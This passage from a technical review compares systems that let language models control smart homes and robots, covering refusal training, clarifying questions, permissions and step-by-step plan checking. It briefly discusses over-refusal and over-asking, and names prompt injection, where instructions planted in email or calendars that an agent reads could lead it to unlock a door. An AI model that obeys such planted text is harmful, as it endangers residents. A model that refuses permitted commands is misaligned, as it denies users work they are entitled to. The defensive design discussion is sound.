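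But TRAIL can't return to an earlier choice, so if it picks the wrong room, the right device never appears among the options. Masood and colleagues don't report testing TRAIL against a single flat list, so it isn't clear how much of its accuracy comes from the tree.

#### Finding the parameter

Ordinary code reads any number stated in the request. For settings such as a fan mode, the model chooses from the declared options. If the request gives no number, as in "make it a bit warmer", TRAIL offers the model a few evenly spaced values from the allowed range, then narrows the range around the value it picks.

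TRAIL got six of the seven requests in the example home right. Its one mistake was on "make it a bit warmer", when the thermostat was at 21°C and it chose 26°C instead of the expected 22°C. Restricting the model to the allowed range couldn't prevent this error, because 26°C is a valid setting.

### Scoring a robot's skills

Scoring a fixed list of actions was already familiar in robotics. SayCan, a 2022 system, has a library of robot skills and gives each skill two scores. *SAVOR* (2025), a study of robots that help people eat, describes these as the skill's relevance to the instruction and its predicted likelihood of success. If someone asks for peas, for example, skewering and scooping are both relevant, but scooping is more likely to succeed.

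The second score reflects the state of the surroundings. In the SAVOR version, a separate model uses a camera image to predict whether each of six skills would work. This can catch problems that a registry of skills can't, such as food that is too soft to skewer. But a system that always picks the option with the highest combined score will choose one even when every score is low, so it also needs a threshold or a way to do nothing.

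Some newer systems ask the language model itself whether an instruction is feasible. *CATWAY* (2026) prompts the model for the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It also uses a separate yes-or-no question to check whether the instruction needs an object, location or capability that the robot lacks. This approach needs no trained predictor of success, but it depends on a kind of judgement that models often get wrong.

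Decision models can also choose a robot's next action from a list, though they are much better at single choices than at long tasks. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) had Jev choose every step in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Jev completed 35% of the unseen tasks, compared with 54.5% for a Qwen model.

In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in a collection that includes web shopping, coding, games and robotics. Jev and Qwen3.5-9B each chose correctly in 67.8% of single-step decisions. On long tasks, the best language model succeeded 32.9% of the time, while four small decision models succeeded at most 3.1% of the time. A sequence of valid commands can still fail to complete a task, so a robot also needs a check on its whole plan.

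### Training on refusals

Yin and colleagues found that training a model to call tools can make it invent more tools. Results are better when the training examples include requests the model should refuse.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HomeBench's 138,917 training requests, more than a third of which are wholly impossible. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Most of the improvement came in the first pass through the data. The trained model did better on every type of request than GPT-4o given four examples. Training raised its exact-match rate on invalid requests from 14% or less to above 80%.

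Exact match stayed below 70% on mixed instructions and on valid requests for several devices. On a typical mixed instruction, a model that gets each part right about 94% of the time would score 70%. The model still failed to use facts in the prompt and refused some requests that the home's devices could carry out.

Li and colleagues also added two types of device, beds and pet feeders, that were absent from the training data, and found similar results. This is encouraging, but the test didn't include a new home.

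Seo and colleagues used far fewer examples for SimuHome. They collected 204 runs in which GPT-5.1 had succeeded, half of them on impossible requests, and trained two smaller models to imitate them. These are success rates in percent, before and after training:

| Request | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question, possible | 44 → 52 | 82 → 82 |
| Question, impossible | 32 → 58 | 66 → 88 |
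| Explicit command, possible | 28 → 24 | 52 → 58 |
| Explicit command, impossible | 8 → 30 | 68 → 74 |
| Indirect request, possible | 12 → 22 | 62 → 64 |
| Indirect request, impossible | 10 → 18 | 30 → 32 |

The largest gain, 26 points, was on questions about absent devices, such as asking for the modes of a fan that isn't there. A wrong answer to such a question doesn't operate any device. On commands to absent devices, Gemma gained 22 points but still failed 70% of the time, and Qwen gained 6 points, or three episodes out of 50. Gemma lost 4 points on commands that could be carried out, a difference of two episodes, which is too few to show that training caused false refusals.

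Seo and colleagues suggest that refusals are easy to imitate because they follow one pattern: the agent looks up the device, finds that it is missing, and says so. Indirect requests don't fit this pattern as well. For example, an air conditioner may exist, but the agent has to notice that it is already running at full power.

### TRAIL against a trained generator

Masood and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, the model JevK5 is based on, to write commands in the usual way. They used about 22,000 HomeBench requests, many of which GPT-5 had reworded to sound more natural. TRAIL's model learned from 100,000 single choices taken from the same data. At each level of the tree, "none" was the correct answer in up to half of the examples, so TRAIL's results reflect its training to refuse as well as its use of a list.

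They compared the two on two sets of requests. Trek-Base has 14,166 requests for HomeBench's 100 homes, which both systems had seen in training. Trek-Robust has about 2,000 requests in which the home, its description or the wording has changed. These are exact-match scores in percent:

| Test | TRAIL | Trained generator | Same generator, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trek-Base | 86.2 | 89.7 | 49.5 |
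| Trek-Robust | 85.3 | 69.8 | 45.1 |

The trained generator scored higher than TRAIL in familiar homes, however the request was worded. On HomeBench's original sentences, the generator scored 99.8% and TRAIL 99.4%. Both scores were far above those of any model in the original study, though Masood and colleagues had removed requests with faulty answers. When a person stated only a goal, such as "It is too bright in the kitchen", the generator's score fell to 77.1% and TRAIL's to 70.3%.

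The test also makes it easier for TRAIL to split a request into its parts than it would be in a real home. GPT-5 had instructions to join the parts of a reworded request with ". Also,", which clearly marks where to split them.

On Trek-Robust the generator lost 20 points and TRAIL lost one. The breakdown shows where the difference comes from:

| What changed | TRAIL | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
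| Capability information missing or unknown | 88.5 | 24.5 |
| Result depends on the device's current value | 99.5 | 47.0 |
| Commands written in another system's style | 91.5 | 60.0 |
| One fact about the home | 85.1 | 79.9 |
| Device lacks the operation or has a new one | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| New home with new rooms and device types | 68.5 | 67.0 |
| New names for rooms or devices | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Same registry in another format | 85.5 | 91.0 |
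| Registry enlarged to as many as 1,000 operations | 90.5 | 95.0 |

The first three rows account for 14.8 points of the 15.5-point gap between the two systems. In completely new homes, TRAIL led by only 1.5 points (three requests out of 200). It did not lead in the enlarged homes, where choosing by room and device should help most.

The gap between TRAIL and the generator was widest on requests with missing information, where the registry hides the necessary operation or marks it as unknown, so the correct response is always to refuse. TRAIL can't select an operation that isn't listed, but the generator can still write one it learned in training. A rule-based verifier would reject many of those commands, so adding one to a trained generator might bring it much closer to TRAIL, though Masood and colleagues didn't test that combination.

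A model can also score high in this category by refusing too often. Domux, a small home-control model, scored 69.0% in this category but only 46.7% on Trek-Robust overall. TRAIL's accuracy on the other requests shows that it doesn't simply refuse every request, but the paper doesn't report false refusals separately.

TRAIL does best on requests that depend on the current value because its code handles the arithmetic, which the generator has to do itself. A developer could add the same code to a generator.

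TRAIL's weakest categories, apart from goals, are unfamiliar capabilities and new homes. The new homes in Trek-Robust are harder because they have device types that HomeBench lacks, such as sprinklers and ovens, and often several similar devices in one room. New rooms alone don't seem to be the cause. When Masood and colleagues trained TRAIL on 80 of HomeBench's homes and tested it on the other 20, it scored 86.0%, about the same as when they trained it on all 100.

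High scores on familiar commands can therefore mislead buyers and developers. *SCENIC* (2026) also trains models to write home commands, and all 200 correct answers in its test appear in the inventory of commands used for training. A fair test should include devices and operations absent from the model's training data.

### How long the choices take

TRAIL makes about five choices for an average request, but it is faster than the trained generator because it doesn't write a command token by token. On one NVIDIA RTX A4500 graphics card, TRAIL's median time was 0.166 seconds on Trek-Base and 0.169 seconds on Trek-Robust, compared with 0.531 and 0.643 seconds for the generator.

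TRAIL's speed advantage over the generator is smaller for requests with many parts, because each part needs its own series of choices. On Trek-Base, the slowest tenth of requests took at least 0.80 seconds with TRAIL and 0.90 seconds with the generator.

TRAIL can also store preferences and nicknames, such as "the front light" for the hallway light. In a test of long conversations, this raised its accuracy on the turns that needed memory from 27.7% to 75.6% and its median time from 0.172 to 0.215 seconds. The trained generator, with the whole conversation in its prompt, reached 42.5% accuracy on those turns.

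## Requests that are possible but unclear or unauthorised

If someone in the example home says "turn off the light", a rule-based verifier accepts the command whichever of the two lights the model picks. It would also accept a command to unlock the front door from a visitor who isn't authorised to give it.

A system can respond to an unclear request by acting on its best guess, asking a question or refusing. Refusing makes sense mainly when a wrong guess would be dangerous and nobody is there to answer.

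### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the system's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong action costs W and a question costs Q. If the answer would settle the matter, the system should ask when

(1 − p) × W > Q

In this invented example, asking a question takes 5 seconds of the person's time. Switching off the wrong lamp takes 8, because the person has to notice, say "the other one" and wait. If the person is equally likely to mean either lamp, picking one loses 0.5 × 8 = 4 seconds on average. That is less than the 5 seconds for asking, so the system should pick one.

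Suppose someone in the hall tells a system that controls the door lock to "get the door". The model assigns a 95% probability to their wanting it unlocked for a visitor, but they may want it locked for the night. If the household treats leaving the door unlocked by mistake as equivalent to losing an hour, unlocking it has an expected loss of 0.05 × 3,600 = 180 seconds, and the system should ask. The probability would have to be above 99.8% for the system to unlock the door without asking. Locking the door by mistake does much less harm, so the two operations need different limits, which a single cut-off for every command, like TRAIL's refusal threshold, can't provide.

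The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) likewise treats some uncertainty as acceptable before a reversible action but unacceptable before an irreversible one. It adds a third choice of gathering more information without involving the person.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into a working method called REVOIR. A language model lists what the user might want and weights each possibility. It then simulates the user's answer to a proposed question and estimates the value of the best action after that answer. REVOIR asks the question only if this value, minus a penalty for asking and answering, exceeds the value of acting now.

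In a household-planning test with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of their preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often estimated that asking a question would add nothing. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer, so extra reasoning doesn't replace an explicit comparison of the downsides of asking and not asking.

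The simple formula assumes that the person gives a useful answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, warn that hard questions can lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and then to more questions. For example, "light_1 or light_2?" is probably harder to answer than "Balcony or living room?"

### Using the state to work out what was meant

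Sometimes the snapshot makes a clarifying question unnecessary. Jin and colleagues give the example of a bedroom with two lamps, one on and one off. A person who says "turn on the lamp" presumably means the one that is off, so the system should turn it on without asking. If both are off, it should ask which one.

Ordinary code can apply this rule. It lists the devices that match the person's words and removes those that the command would leave unchanged. If one device remains, the system acts. If several remain, it asks which one the person means, and if none remain, it tells the person that nothing needs to change. For example, if the balcony light is on and the living-room light is off, "turn off the light" would switch off the balcony light.

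The inference depends on the person knowing the state of the home and on the snapshot being right. Suppose the living-room bulb has burnt out but the snapshot still lists that light as on. If someone sitting in the dark says "turn on the light" and the balcony light is off, the rule turns on the balcony light instead.

Mistakes with doors are worse. In a home where the front door is locked and the back door is unlocked, a person who wants to go out the back might say "unlock the door" without knowing that it is already unlocked. The rule would then unlock the front door, because that is the only door the command would change. Having only one candidate left doesn't make a mistake less harmful, so the system should still compare the possible consequences before unlocking anything.

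People can also be wrong when they correct a machine. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) studies household agents whose users make true and false claims about the surroundings. Its method checks a claim against the environment before relying on it. In a smart home, the program can often do this by reading the device's current state instead of asking the user another question.

### DS-IA on the 50 SAGE tasks

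Jin and colleagues tested whether DS-IA asks the user questions at the right times on 50 tasks. The tasks come from *SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) and were written for a home with two televisions, a refrigerator, a dishwasher and four lights. In their own tests, Rivkin's team switched off their agent's tool for asking the user so that the tests could run unattended. They also noticed that the tool could make the agent over-cautious, because the agent asked the user instead of consulting other sources.

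Jin and colleagues switched the tool back on and ran both SAGE and DS-IA with GPT-4o-mini. On clear tasks, which an agent should complete without asking, SAGE succeeded 42.86% of the time and DS-IA 71.43%. On ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask, both systems scored 75%.

The paper doesn't say how many tasks were clear and how many were ambiguous. If the two groups add up to 50, only two splits fit the percentages. With 42 clear tasks and eight ambiguous ones, DS-IA would have completed 30 clear tasks and SAGE 18, and each system would have asked correctly in six of the ambiguous cases. With 14 clear tasks and 36 ambiguous ones, DS-IA would have completed ten clear tasks and SAGE six.

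The first split seems more likely, since Rivkin and colleagues designed the tasks to run without questions. A gain of 12 tasks out of 42 is unlikely to be chance. But a score of six out of eight is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 97%, so the equal scores are weak evidence that DS-IA still asks when it should.

The breakdown by task type is based on even fewer tasks. The last column gives the smallest number of tasks that could produce both percentages.

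| Type of task | SAGE (%) | DS-IA (%) | Smallest number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request | 33.33 | 70.83 | 24 |
| Working out which device | 46.15 | 69.44 | None up to 50 |
| Personal preferences | 27.27 | 54.55 | 11 |
| Waiting for a condition | 25.00 | 100.00 | 4 |
| Several commands | 62.50 | 62.50 | 8 |
| Simple command | 57.14 | 85.71 | 7 |

The perfect score may therefore come from four tasks. The second row matters most for requests like "turn off the light", but its two percentages can't both come from the same set of 50 or fewer tasks. Either one percentage is a misprint or the two systems were tested on different tasks.

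Jin and colleagues also conclude that SAGE asked redundant questions in over half the clear tasks. The score doesn't establish that, because an agent can fail a clear task in other ways. For example, they attribute some of SAGE's failures on simple commands to badly formatted output.

DS-IA's printed algorithm has no step for asking the user a clarifying question. Stage 1 would label "turn on the lamp" valid even if two lamps were off. A developer copying the design would need to add a separate label for ambiguous requests and a way to pass the matching devices to the component that writes the question.

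### KnowNo and its threshold for asking

When the state leaves several possibilities open, the model's own confidence may help. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo, which decides when a robot should ask. One of their examples is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

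1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers the resulting multiple-choice question. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses.

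The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. For each of N examples, the program calculates κ = 1 − (score of the correct option), which is large when the model gave the correct option a low score. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the error rate the user will accept and the brackets mean "round up". Call this value q. The program then keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q.

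With 99 examples and an accepted error rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest value is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts.

The method works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the sorted values. So it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the first 90, where the correct option passes the threshold. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the lowest score of any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

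#### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the correct option will be among those it keeps in at least a chosen share of cases. For this to mean that the robot completes the task equally often, four things must hold:

- New requests come from the same mix of situations as the examples.
- The text describes the objects in the scene correctly.
- The person chooses the right option when asked.
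- The robot can carry out the chosen step.

The last condition was not met in an office kitchen, where a robot had to pick up objects and put them in drawers or bins. Against a target of 85%, KnowNo produced a correct plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, it completed 51%.

The guarantee is also an average over all requests. If one request in six concerns a lock, a system could reach 90% overall while getting 98% of the other requests right but only half of the lock requests. A developer should therefore calibrate dangerous operations separately.

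KnowNo asks a lot of questions. In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which were in the prompt. It completed 74% of the tasks, close to the 75% target and well above the 38% it completed without help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials, and few people would accept questions that often when using a light switch. Someone also has to label the examples, and labelling 400 took Ren and colleagues 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

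#### Is confidence evidence about the room?

Jin and colleagues object to this approach, arguing that "linguistic confidence" is not the same as "physical truth". A model may be very confident about a bedroom air conditioner that doesn't exist.

KnowNo's guarantee holds even when the model's confidence scores are poor, because it measures how the scores relate to correct answers and sets its threshold accordingly. Poor scores do lead to more questions. When Ren and colleagues tried the kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, KnowNo still arrived at a correct plan 87% of the time, but the share of tasks in which it needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

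This answers the objection for the average request, provided the examples resemble the home. It doesn't help with a particular bedroom, but a lookup can show which devices that room has. The two methods are easy to combine. A verifier like DS-IA's can first remove the options that name absent devices, and KnowNo can then apply its threshold to the rest. If the lookup never removes a correct option, the guarantee still holds and the person gets fewer questions.

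*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any step. The system predicts the results of several possible movements and describes each in words. A vision-language model then narrows down a list of these descriptions and "none of the above", again using a threshold from conformal prediction. If several options remain, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements, which takes much more effort than answering a question.

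### Asking about the right things

A system that asked about every request would meet KnowNo's guarantee, so the guarantee can't show whether the questions are sensible. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) can be used to test this. It contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each pair made up of a clear and an ambiguous version of the same task. In one pair, the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass mug, and the robot must pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" in the clear version and "a mug" in the ambiguous one.

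They sort the ambiguous tasks by what the robot needs to know:

| Type | Share of pairs | Should the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference, such as which mug | 42% | Always |
| Common sense, such as using a toaster to toast bread | 42.5% | Seldom |
| Safety, such as choosing a plate for the microwave | 15.5% | Seldom, but an obvious question is more acceptable here |

Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, two other methods based on conformal prediction, and a simple prompt that had the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain". Most combinations of method and model either almost never asked for clarification or almost always did. The methods should have kept more options for the ambiguous version of a task than for the clear one, but the best combination did so in only 44% of pairs, and KnowNo with GPT-4 did so in 16%. GPT models in particular often gave one option a far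 higher score than the others, so only that option remained and the robot didn't ask.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The distinction between types of ambiguity is still useful. A program that counts matching objects may treat two white mugs and two lamps as equally ambiguous, but choosing the wrong mug may not matter.

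#### Looking before asking

*Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents SG-CoT, a system that relies on lookups rather than model confidence. A vision-language model builds a scene graph from a camera image. The language model can search this graph for objects with a given property, or for relations between objects, before it acts or asks a question.

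In one example, a person wants the block inside the red bowl moved to the green bowl. The model searches for red bowls and finds two. It then looks up their contents and finds a yellow block in one and a blue block in the other. It can now reply, "Did you mean the yellow block or the blue block?", which is easier to answer than a general request for clarification.

Rana and colleagues ran 400 simulated trials with blocks and bowls on a table, 100 for each of three kinds of problem and 100 with clear instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were as follows, compared with Inner Monologue, an earlier method that uses feedback from the environment:

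| Problem | SG-CoT noticed it | SG-CoT finished the task | Inner Monologue noticed it | Inner Monologue finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects match | 77% | 51% | 70% | 62% |
| The object is absent | 96% | 86% | 81% | 48% |
| The instruction is vague | 99% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

SG-CoT did worst when two objects matched the request, as with the two lights. It noticed the ambiguity more often than Inner Monologue but completed fewer tasks. Rana and colleagues suggest that an absent object is easier to notice because the search returns nothing, whereas with two red blocks the model can pick either and appear to have done what the person said. Code that counts the matches and stops when there are two would prevent the model from doing this.

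The paper does not report a separate score for clear instructions. If the overall detection score of 80% is the average of all four groups, SG-CoT handled only about 48% of the clear instructions correctly, so it may have asked many unnecessary questions. It made about four model calls per task. All trials were in simulation, where the camera image is cleaner than in a real kitchen.

Searching the graph step by step seems to help. When the model received the whole graph at once and couldn't search it, it completed 39% of tasks, down from 78%. *SMH-Bench* found a similar effect in smart homes, where live queries helped 12 of 13 models with vague or incomplete requests.

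### Commands from someone without the right to give them

A command can be valid and clear but come from an unauthorised source. A guest may ask the assistant to unlock the front door, or a child may ask it to turn on the oven. The source may also be text that the assistant reads. SAGE, for instance, can read email, calendars and television schedules, and their contents go into the same prompt as the user's request. If someone has planted an instruction in that text, the model may follow it as if the user had given it.

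The snapshot can't reveal any of this, because the lock exists and can be unlocked. The program also needs to know who is asking and what that person may do. It can store this as a table of permissions and check it in ordinary code after the other tests:

| Operation | Resident | Child | Guest | Text the agent has read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a light on or off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
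| Lock the front door | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlock the front door | After confirmation | No | No | No |
| Turn on the oven | After confirmation | No | No | No |

Permissions should apply to operations as well as devices, since locking and unlocking a door carry different risks. Limiting which devices are exposed to an assistant restricts what it can control, but doesn't distinguish a resident from a guest. Speaker recognition can help with this, and SAGE uses it to keep each person's preferences separate. But speaker recognition can misidentify people, so a recognised voice alone shouldn't be enough to unlock a door.

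The last column is the hardest to enforce. If a resident asks for a summary of the day's email and the model then writes an unlock command, the program may approve the command because it comes from a resident's session. The program should therefore treat everything the agent reads as information that can't authorise a command. It also needs a safeguard outside the model, because the model may not keep information and commands apart.

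Commands to locks and ovens should require confirmation by an authorised person, for example with a button or code on their phone. Ordinary code should write the confirmation message, such as "Unlock the front door?", from the command so that the model can't misdescribe the action. The approval should cover only that command and expire quickly. People who have to confirm every lamp command will learn to approve without reading, so only operations with serious consequences should need confirmation.

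Limiting the agent's access also reduces the damage if these checks fail. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their Home Assistant agent a temporary access token that the user could revoke at any time, and a set of tools that excluded the operating system and network settings. When they asked for restricted functions, the agent tried to get the information with its other tools but failed. They had left critical devices out of the home, so the test doesn't show how well these limits would protect a lock. The token also gave the agent a privileged user's access. Without a separate check of who is speaking, a guest talking to such an agent would have the same access.

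## Checking a robot's plan step by step

Software can check a command to a lamp without considering other commands. But each action in a robot's plan changes what the robot can do next, so the plan can fail even if every object in it exists and the robot can perform each action individually.

### Why a lookup passes a plan that fails

Suppose someone asks a one-armed robot to put the milk on the table. The milk is in the fridge, the fridge is closed, and the model writes this plan:

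```
1. go_to(fridge)
2. take(milk, fridge)
3. go_to(table)
4. put(milk, table)
```

All four steps pass a lookup, because the scene graph contains the milk, the fridge and the table, and go, take and put are among the robot's skills. But the plan has no step for opening the fridge, so the robot fails at step 2.

A plan check needs the current state, the preconditions and effects of each action, and the goal. The state s is a set of facts, such as `closed(fridge)`. Each action a has a set of preconditions, pre(a), and two sets of effects: add(a) contains the facts it makes true, and del(a) the facts it makes false. The state after the action is

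f(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a) if pre(a) ⊆ s, and ⊥ otherwise

where ⊆ means that the state contains every precondition, ∪ joins two sets, and ⊥ marks an action that cannot run. The checker starts from the current state s₀ and computes s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), then s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), and so on. The plan is valid if no step gives ⊥ and the last state contains every fact in the goal.

These are the rules for the robot in the example:

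| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `go_to(x)` | None | `near(x)` | `near` for everything else |
| `open(c)` | `near(c)`, `closed(c)`, `hand_empty` | `open(c)` | `closed(c)` |
| `close(c)` | `near(c)`, `open(c)`, `hand_empty` | `closed(c)` | `open(c)` |
| `take(o, c)` | `near(c)`, `in(o, c)`, `open(c)`, `hand_empty` | `holding(o)` | `in(o, c)`, `hand_empty` |
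| `put(o, t)` | `near(t)`, `holding(o)` | `on(o, t)`, `hand_empty` | `holding(o)` |

At the start, the state is `near(table)`, `closed(fridge)`, `in(milk, fridge)` and `hand_empty`. The goal is `on(milk, table)` and `closed(fridge)`, because people expect the door to be shut afterwards. Step 1 replaces `near(table)` with `near(fridge)`. Step 2 needs four facts, but the state is missing one of them, `open(fridge)`, so the check stops there.

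Inserting `open(fridge)` before step 2 lets every action run, but the plan is still invalid because it leaves the door open. The robot can't close the door straight after taking the milk, because its only hand is full. It has to put the milk on the table first and then go back:

```
1. go_to(fridge)
2. open(fridge)
3. take(milk, fridge)
4. go_to(table)
5. put(milk, table)
6. go_to(fridge)
7. close(fridge)
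```

The checker itself is short. In this Python version, each action has a name and three sets of facts:

```
def check_plan(state, plan, goal):
    for number, action in enumerate(plan, start=1):
        missing = action.needs - state
        if missing:
            return f"step {number}: {action.name} needs {sorted(missing)}"
        state = (state - action.removes) | action.adds
    unmet = goal - state
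    if unmet:
        return f"goal not reached: {sorted(unmet)}"
    return None
```

For the first plan, it returns "step 2: take(milk, fridge) needs ['open(fridge)']".

This code treats any fact missing from the state as false. That works in a simulator, but a real robot's state may not record whether the fridge is open. The robot should then check the fridge before accepting or rejecting a plan that depends on whether it is open.

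### Returning the errors to the model

In robot planning, the practice of having a model propose a plan, checking it and returning the errors goes back to SayPlan. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2023), in *SayPlan*, adapted the idea from a system that returned compiler errors to a model writing code. SayPlan works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a plan from the relevant part of a scene graph.
2. A route planner fills in the path between rooms.
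3. A simulator runs the plan forward on the graph. If the robot tries to take a banana from a closed fridge, for example, the simulator returns "cannot pick up banana".
4. The model reads the message and writes a new plan, up to five times.

Rana, Haviland and colleagues tested SayPlan in an office with 37 rooms and a house with 28. Its plans could run from start to finish in all the simple tasks and 86.6% of the long ones. Two versions without the feedback loop reached at most 13.3% on the long tasks. The paper doesn't report planning times or the average number of model calls.

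A plan that can run may still do the wrong thing. Only 73.3% of SayPlan's plans for long tasks did what the person wanted, because the simulator checks whether each action is possible but doesn't compare the final state with a goal. It would accept an executable plan to fetch juice when the person asked for milk.

The wording of the error probably matters too, because "the fridge is closed" identifies the problem to fix, while the model has to infer the cause from "cannot pick up banana". The planners that Chakraborty and colleagues tested likewise made better corrections after specific feedback.

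### Existence and location rules

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved LLM and Motion Planning for Generalized Multi-Object Collection in Large Scene Graphs*, published a simpler feasibility checker in July 2025. Their robot collects objects from around a large home. For each request, a language model writes three candidate plans, and the checker rejects a plan if

- it names an object, a piece of furniture or a room that isn't in the scene graph
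- the robot takes or places an object at a different piece of furniture from the one it went to
- the robot places an object that it hasn't picked up.

The checker also tests the preconditions of the robot's three actions: navigating, picking up and placing. If it finds a fault, it adds the fault to the prompt and the model writes another plan. The printed algorithm sets no limit on the number of attempts. A developer should add one, because the loop would never end if the model kept repeating a mistake.

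This checker would pass the faulty milk plan. It has no action for opening anything and doesn't record whether a container is closed.

The printed action rules also omit the facts that an action makes false. Picking up a cup adds "holding cup" but doesn't remove "hand free". A program that followed these rules literally would let the robot pick up a second object while still holding the first. The actual program may handle this correctly, but anyone copying the rules would need to include the facts that each action makes false.

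Yang and colleagues tested the whole system in a simulated home with nine rooms, 26 pieces of furniture and 30 objects. Each of the ten missions had three requests and took up to 24 actions. They report a 30% improvement over SayPlan and another earlier system on a measure that combines distance, time, collisions and failures. But they didn't test the system without the checker, so the checker's contribution is unknown. They also don't report how many plans it rejected or how long planning took.

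The detailed results also show that much can go wrong after a plan passes the check. The system retrieved only four of nine objects, and its pick-and-place success rate was never above 40% for any object. A scene graph can show that a cup is on a table, but not whether the robot's arm can reach it.

### Checking each action as the model proposes it

Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, check one action at a time. In their system, SCLPlan, the language model proposes an action, sees the result and then proposes the next. SCLPlan also uses a classical planner, a search program that finds a sequence of actions leading from one state to another. If the model proposes `take(milk, fridge)`, SCLPlan does the following:

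1. It gives the planner a temporary goal, which is to make all the preconditions of `take(milk, fridge)` true.
2. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches this goal from the current state.
3. If the sequence is empty, the preconditions already hold and the robot takes the milk.
4. If the sequence contains actions, such as going to the fridge and opening it, the robot performs those first and then takes the milk.

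The same search therefore finds the problem and fixes it. In the full system, a language model also translates the person's request into a formal goal. The planner then tries to solve the whole task, and the model proposes actions only if the planner fails.

Byrd and colleagues tested the parts separately, in ALFWorld's text-based household tasks, in the three-dimensional household simulator AI2Thor, and on a four-legged Spot robot with an arm. These are the success rates:

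| Test | Model | Model alone | With precondition check | With check and whole-task planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 35.1% | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | GPT-4o | 61.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| AI2Thor, 16 tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| AI2Thor, 16 tasks | GPT-4o | 5 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Spot robot, 10 tasks | GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

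In ALFWorld, 23% of the actions GPT-4o proposed had unmet preconditions. After the planner intervened, the agent could carry out 70% of those actions.

The check also reduced token use because the planner supplied about a fifth of the actions without calling the model. Byrd and colleagues ran ten ALFWorld tasks ten times each, and GPT-4o used an average of 23,100 tokens alone, 15,500 with the check and 3,800 with the full system. They don't report planning times or the number of model calls.

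The whole-task planner found a complete plan for at least 94% of the ALFWorld tasks but hardly ever found one in AI2Thor. The AI2Thor tasks include "Cook an egg", but no action is called "cook", so the model has to work out that cooking means using a pan and a stove. In such tasks, the check on each action provided most of the benefit.

The results on the real robot are much weaker evidence than the ALFWorld results. With the check, the robot completed five tasks that the model alone had failed, but it failed three that the model alone had completed. Each method apparently had one attempt at each task, so a few dropped objects could explain the difference.

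SCLPlan's precondition check makes an action possible without testing whether it is useful. If the model mistakenly proposes taking the juice, the planner opens the fridge so that the robot can do so. Preventing this requires comparing the whole plan with the person's goal.

### Rolling the plan forward and repairing it

GAVEL makes that comparison before the robot moves. In this system, which Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, describe, the robot has nine actions, with four kinds of precondition: the robot must be near the object, the object must support the action, the robot's hand must be free or holding the right thing, and any container around the object must be open. GAVEL also requires the robot to close whatever it opened and switch off dangerous appliances. It plans as follows:

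1. Small trained models extract the objects and the goal from the request.
2. A language model writes the plan.
3. Code runs the plan forward on the scene graph and stops at the first unmet precondition. If the plan reaches the end, the code checks the goal and the rules about closing and switching off.
4. If the fault has an obvious correction, the code edits the plan. For a closed container, for example, it inserts a trip to the container and an action to open it.
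5. The code repeats steps 3 and 4 until the plan is valid, no edit applies, or an edit would recreate an earlier version of the plan. It keeps the best version.
6. If faults remain, GAVEL returns them to the language model. The limit is a small number of model calls, such as five.

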